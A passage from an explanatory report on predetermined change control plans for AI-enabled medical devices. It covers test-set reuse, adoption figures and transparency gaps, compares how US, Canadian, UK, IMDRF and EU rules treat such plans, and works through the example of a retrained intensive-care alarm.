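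The standard remedy is to make each test stricter, but this can also block good updates. If a developer plans 15 tests and chooses each change based on earlier passes and failures, there are 32,767 possible tests across all the paths the process could take. Dividing a 10% risk of error equally among them allows each test a risk of about three in a million.

Feng and colleagues made the correction less severe in two ways. First, when an update passes, its share of the permitted error goes to later tests. Second, the developer writes down in advance how it would retrain the model if it ignored the test results. The actual updates usually resemble these planned ones, so the tests can be less strict. In a simulation with 800 test cases and mostly beneficial updates, an average of two updates passed under the standard correction, and the final AUC was 0.75. Under the best new method, an average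 of 5.5 passed, and the final AUC was 0.80. The new methods also did better, by smaller margins, on real intensive-care records with models that predicted dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead.

The best method for reusing a test set suits a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) because the manufacturer already has to describe its retraining procedure in advance. The method protects the test set by revealing only whether each update passed. But FDA wants the labeling to give the device's current performance, and a developer who sees detailed figures from the reused cases learns more about those cases. The manufacturer might therefore need a separate set of cases for the published figures.

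In its guidance, FDA asks manufacturers what they will do to prevent this kind of learning, but it does not recommend a method or limit how many times they may reuse a test set. IMVARIA has tested two versions of Fibresolve on the same patients, which is far less worrying than 50 attempts on 100 cases. The risk would grow if it tested many more versions on those patients.

### How many devices have plans

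By August 2024, FDA's public databases listed about three dozen authorized devices with plans, according to a count by Brendan O'Leary, a consultant and former FDA official, in Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* He found that the number had risen markedly that year, mainly among cardiovascular and radiology devices.

Almarie and colleagues found plans for 28 (16.7%) of the 168 machine-learning devices that FDA authorized in 2024. Radiology had the most plans, with 15, but only 12% of its 125 devices had one, compared with 30% of other devices. US companies included plans for 24% of their devices, and foreign companies for 11%.

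FDA published its final guidance only in December 2024, so these figures mostly describe early adopters. Use was still low in 2026. In a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most manufacturers of AI devices were not using plans, and called this a "missed opportunity" to improve the devices (as reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

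Some manufacturers without plans may have little use for one because they don't expect to make changes that would otherwise need a submission. Yarmela Pavlovic, the chief regulatory officer at the device maker Medtronic, told a panel covered by RAPS that plans suit only such changes. Other manufacturers may be waiting to see how FDA treats the first plans. BioWorld reported in February 2025 that Nick Decker, a regulatory policy director at Roche Diagnostics, thought both FDA and industry were moving carefully.

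Much less is known about what the plans allow. Almarie and colleagues counted plans but did not classify the changes in them. On the panel that RAPS covered, Paulsen, an FDA official, mentioned "a handful" of authorized plans for changes such as adding a compatible device or a human genetic variant.

A count of plans does not show how many updates manufacturers have released. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) noted that no one had systematically analyzed updates across AI medical devices, and set out to do so using FDA's authorizations. It separated retraining from other kinds of update, and used models that detect a collapsed lung to test whether retraining on a target population consistently improved performance. The updates it studied were from before plans were common, so it provides a baseline but does not measure how well plans work.

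### What outsiders can see

When FDA authorizes a device, it or the manufacturer usually publishes a summary of the evidence. FDA recommends that the summary describe the planned changes, the tests, the performance each change must reach and how users will hear about updates. Manufacturers can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A 510(k) applicant can promise to supply the information on request instead of publishing a summary, and FDA expects that information to include the details of the plan.

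The summaries often omit basic facts. Almarie and colleagues found both sensitivity and specificity in only 49 of the 168 summaries from 2024, though these measures do not suit every device. Only 73 summaries gave the test patients' sex, and only 26 gave their race or ethnicity. Without such details, an outsider cannot tell whether a later version works better or worse for a particular group.

Updates made under a plan are even harder to follow. Before the plans existed, a significant change to a 510(k) device led to a new clearance, which appeared in FDA's public database. Under a plan, the manufacturer records the change in its own files and tells users. FDA's guidance does not provide for a public register of these updates. A new version may need a new unique device identifier, a code that distinguishes one version or model of a device from another, but the identifier does not include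 the updated software's test results.

Hospitals can expect to learn about an update from the labeling or release notes, but patients and independent researchers may never hear of it. The Fibresolve results are public because the developers published a paper. The full design and training procedure are still proprietary, and researchers must ask the authors for the model's outputs.

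## How Canada, the UK, the IMDRF and the EU have taken up the idea

FDA's authorization of a plan applies only in the US. If other regulators require an application for every significant update, a manufacturer must either hold back the new model everywhere or run different versions in different countries. Regulators have so far tried to agree on what a plan should contain, but have made less progress on its legal force. By mid-2026 a manufacturer could use a PCCP in Canada, but the UK and the EU had only proposed adding PCCPs to their device laws.

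### Five joint principles

On October 24, 2023, FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) issued five principles for plans covering machine-learning devices. The British edition, MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023), gives them as follows:

1. Focused and bounded: the manufacturer lists specific changes within the original intended use. It explains how it will test them, and how it will stop or reverse a change that misses its performance criteria.
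2. Risk-based: the manufacturer manages risk from design through to use, and checks that the changes, singly and together, stay appropriate for the device and its surroundings.
3. Evidence-based: the manufacturer measures benefits and risks before and after each change, using methods it can justify scientifically and clinically.
4. Transparent: the manufacturer tells users and other stakeholders how the device performs before and after a change, and describes the data behind it. It also plans how to detect and respond to unexpected performance.
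5. Total product lifecycle: the manufacturer keeps considering the views of everyone affected, and monitors, reports and responds to safety concerns for as long as the device is in use.

The five principles are not binding, and the three regulators noted that each country may implement plans in its own way. The principles also contain no numbers, so a manufacturer could follow all five and still choose a non-inferiority margin as wide as the ten points in Fibresolve's plan.

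### Canada's draft and its "known risk" test

Health Canada licenses devices in Classes II, III and IV, with the riskiest in Class IV. Its *Draft guidance document* (2023) describes PCCPs for all three classes and appeared in September, a month before the joint principles. The plan has the same three parts as in the US, under slightly different names: a change description, a change protocol and an impact assessment. The manufacturer includes the plan as a separate section of the licence application and mentions it in the cover letter.

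In the change description, the manufacturer gives the device's starting performance and the limits within which it may vary over time. For each change, the manufacturer states the trigger, the cause, the expected effect, the planned frequency and who will make the change, such as the manufacturer, a clinician, a patient or the software itself. This gives hospitals more room to adapt a model themselves than FDA's guidance does, though Health Canada did not explain how a manufacturer would supervise them.

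The protocol in Health Canada's draft covers data, retraining and release, much as FDA's does, with separate headings for risk management, monitoring and corrective actions such as returning to an earlier version. The impact assessment goes a little further than FDA's by asking manufacturers to consider how the combined changes affect the clinical workflow and other medical devices. This comes closer to addressing the objection by Gerke and colleagues that a better model can still make nurses respond worse. Manufacturers would have to consider how nurses respond to the changes, but the draft did not require them to test this.

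A Canadian plan can't include changes to the medical conditions, purposes or uses of the device. Among the changes it can include, Health Canada singled out those that need authorization in advance "to address a known risk", such as retraining to counter the loss of accuracy when patients or input data change. FDA requires only that a change maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. Health Canada's wording doesn't rule out other changes, but a manufacturer that wanted to support a new smartphone camera would have more trouble naming the risk it was addressing.

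Once Health Canada has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying to amend the licence. For a change outside the plan, or to the plan itself, the manufacturer must decide whether the change is "significant" under the ordinary rules and therefore needs an amendment. Those rules apply mainly to Class III and IV devices, so a plan probably saves the maker of a Class II device less work.

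### The final Canadian guidance

Marc Lamoureux, who managed Health Canada's digital health division, said at a conference in October 2024 that the agency was already accepting plans, although it had not finished its guidance (Al-Faruque, 2024, *Health Canada digital health head says AI/ML guidance imminent*). He credited the US and Japanese regulators with the concept.

Health Canada published the final version, *Pre-market guidance for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2025), that February and kept the three-part plan. It softened the wording on Good Machine Learning Practice. In the draft, it asked manufacturers to describe how they had "adopted" the practice, but it now asks how they have "considered" and implemented it, according to Fasken's *Pre-Market Considerations for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

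Other edits respond to generative AI. The draft gave "language models" as one example of a training algorithm. According to BLG's *Health Canada's evolving regulatory framework for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2025), the final list includes transformers and generative pre-trained transformers, the family behind today's chatbots. Under the final version, manufacturers should also consider the risk of confabulated or misleading outputs, but the additions don't explain how to test for it.

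Health Canada has since reissued the guidance. Its official list, *Guidance documents on medical devices*, dates the current edition April 1, 2026, one day after new guidance on significant changes. The certification body NSF reviewed both in *New Health Canada Guidance Documents for Medical Devices Published (March/April 2026)* (2026) and concluded that more software changes will now need a licence amendment. If so, a plan has become more useful in Canada, because changes made under a plan do not count as significant.

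Health Canada's *Draft guidance on how to interpret 'significant change' of a medical device* gives the example of a phone app that detects skin cancer and is retrained, giving it new model parameters that alter its sensitivity and specificity. This ordinary retraining is a significant change unless a predetermined change control plan lists it.

Canada also has two ways of learning about updates after it has authorized a plan. First, according to the same Health Canada draft, manufacturers must report non-significant changes at the annual licence renewal if the changes affect information filed with the application. Second, Canada can attach terms and conditions to a licence, which can require manufacturers to run further tests and submit the results. Since January 1, 2026, the health minister has been able to impose or amend such terms at any point in a device's life, according to NSF. Lamoureux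 said in 2024 that Health Canada was already requiring monitoring of some higher-risk devices to check that their data applied to Canadian patients.

These powers partly address the weakness in the American scheme, where the test results for each update normally stay in the manufacturer's files. But they help only if Health Canada chooses to use them, and an annual report to the regulator does not inform patients or researchers.

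### The UK has a policy but no statute

In the UK, the MHRA supports the plans, but as of mid-2026 the law did not provide for them. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* describes them as "not yet formalised" in the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, the main UK device law. A British manufacturer can write a plan and discuss it with the body that assesses its device, but the plan doesn't give the manufacturer a statutory right to skip a later assessment.

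The AI Airlock is MHRA's regulatory sandbox, where companies and regulators work through problems with real products before the rules are settled. Its pilot identified three critical, unresolved areas, which the second phase took up. One, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, was how to manage repeated updates through PCCPs and monitoring after sale. So MHRA still regarded the practical questions as open after signing the joint principles in 2023.

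On May 8, 2026, MHRA published draft regulations for Great Britain. They would create a PCCP pathway for software devices, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK medical devices reform*. Medilink South West's *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026* notes that this includes AI. The regulations were still a draft on June 5, when the law firm Hill Dickinson wrote about them in *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026). An independent commission on AI in healthcare delivered its recommendations in September, in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), and the government replied on October 6.

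The same draft would create an international reliance route, through which some devices could enter the British market based on another regulator's decision. If a device with an FDA-authorized plan entered this way, someone would have to decide whether Britain was also accepting later updates made under the plan.

### The IMDRF extends the plans to all medical software

The IMDRF took the joint principles to a wider group of regulators in August 2026 with document N90, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. N90 sets no requirements, and each jurisdiction applies the ideas within its own regulations. The document keeps the five principles but extends them to all medical device software, whether or not it uses machine learning. A plan could therefore cover a conventional dose calculator as well as a tumor detector.

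This scope has been criticized for fitting awkwardly with FDA's guidance, which is split into separate documents. FDA wrote its detailed guidance for AI-enabled software and, in August 2024, issued a draft for medical devices in general. A company whose product combines a trained model with ordinary software therefore has one international document and two American ones to follow. This is inconvenient but probably not serious, since the core of the plan is the same in all three.

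N90 is more specific than the 2023 principles in some respects, including acceptance criteria, which should be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. The last condition would be a reasonable ground for questioning a margin as wide as Fibresolve's. N90 is less demanding about openness, because it mentions only intended users and regulators, while the 2023 principles called for information to "users and other stakeholders".

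The IMDRF also lists the difficulties it expects:

- The first application takes longer to prepare and costs more, which can delay the device's launch. The IMDRF suggests adding the plan to the first application for a change instead of the original one.
- Reviewers have more to assess, and in some countries the law gives them no extra time. The IMDRF recommends early discussions and a short list of changes.
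- Manufacturers must trace each change and keep checking that the evidence supports the device after several of them.
- If the manufacturer revises the plan, it may need to apply again.
- Some countries do not accept plans, and those that do may disagree about which changes need review in the first place.

A manufacturer that follows the suggestion to wait for its first change application can launch sooner, but it has no authorized plan if the model starts to lose accuracy in its first months of use. The IMDRF gives no figures for any of these burdens or for the benefits it expects, so a manufacturer can't use N90 to judge whether a plan's benefits would outweigh its burdens.

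The IMDRF and FDA agree that changing an authorized plan will usually need another authorization. The IMDRF adds that "some jurisdictions may allow for some minor changes" without one, but does not name these jurisdictions or define "minor". Canada's approach could allow this, because the manufacturer first asks whether the revision is significant. Correcting a clerical error in a plan hardly needs a regulator's review. A new reference standard might look equally minor but can distort the test results, so the exception needs a narrow definition.

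### The EU exempts planned changes from one law but not yet the other

Two EU laws apply to medical devices that use AI. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a notified body (an independent organization designated by a national authority) assesses most such devices before sale and reviews significant changes afterwards. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements for high-risk AI systems and calls for a new check against them, called a conformity assessment, after any "substantial modification".

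Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a change to a system that continues to learn after sale is not a substantial modification if the company determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This exception less obviously covers a locked model that the manufacturer retrains. However, the Act's definition limits substantial modifications to changes that the company did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, which supports excluding planned retraining as well.

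The Act requires a "detailed description" of the planned changes but does not specify how detailed it must be. It requires neither FDA's table linking each change to a test nor a comparison with the original version. One notified body might accept a paragraph about periodic retraining, while another might want the sample size and margin.

The exception also does not change the Medical Device Regulation, so a planned retraining can be exempt under the AI Act and still need the notified body's approval as a change to the device. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to close this gap by adding PCCPs to the device regulation. Freyer and colleagues welcomed this proposal but doubted that makers of innovative AI could foresee their changes. The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopt it.

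As adopted, the AI Act was to apply its high-risk rules to medical devices from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this to August 2, 2028, at the latest. Its December proposal would also move devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. If that happens, the new plan in the device regulation would matter far more to manufacturers than Article 43(4).

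### One retrained alarm in four markets

Suppose the maker of the intensive-care alarm sells it in the US, Canada, Great Britain and the EU. The alarm is in Class III in Canada, and a notified body assesses it in the EU. The maker now wants to release model A, which cut false alarms and stayed within the three-point margin for sensitivity.

The manufacturer can write one core plan, since all the regulators that describe PCCPs want the same three parts. For Canada, the plan should also state which known risk the retraining addresses. It can name alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding after too many alarms, because Health Canada listed this among the risks to analyze. The Canadian draft also asked for data that adequately represent Canadian patients and clinical practice. If only 200 of the 1,000 test episodes came from Canada, they would be too few to meet the three-point margin on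 their own, as the smaller test of model A showed.

On labeling, Health Canada's 2023 draft suggested telling users which changes the manufacturer intends to make and how often, but FDA and the IMDRF advise leaving unreleased changes out of the labeling.

When model A passes its tests, the position in each market is as follows, with the British and EU entries reflecting the law before the proposed reforms:

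| Market | Legal basis for the plan | Releasing model A | Later widening the margin from three points to six |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Section 515C | Document the change, update the labeling and release | Usually needs FDA's authorization |
| Canada | Device licence that includes the plan | Release without an amendment; report at annual renewal if filed information changes | Needs an amendment if significant, which is likely |
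| Great Britain | None | Follow the ordinary rules for device changes | No authorized plan to revise |
| EU | AI Act exception only | Ask the notified body whether the device regulation requires approval | Outside the AI Act exception if the first assessment did not cover it |

A device that carries the EU's CE mark may not need a separate review in Great Britain, which accepts such devices under transitional arrangements. The government consulted in early 2026 on extending those arrangements indefinitely, according to *Implementation of the future regulations*, MHRA's account of its program. A manufacturer using this route would mainly be waiting for the notified body's review.

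Waiting for European approval could leave hospitals in different markets using different versions of the model. If the manufacturer retrains every three months and European approval takes six months, hospitals in Europe will receive model A when American hospitals are already two versions ahead. The manufacturer would have to monitor and label several versions at once, and a safety problem in one might not exist in another. It could avoid this by holding every update until it could be released in all markets, but American and Canadian nurses would then have the extra false alarms for another six months.

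Two regulators that accept plans may not accept the same one. If Health Canada agreed to the plan only with a margin of 1.5 points, the manufacturer could release Model A in the US but not in Canada, because the model's confidence interval allows for a loss of about 2 points. The simplest remedy is to use the stricter margin in both countries, with a larger test set to make it achievable.
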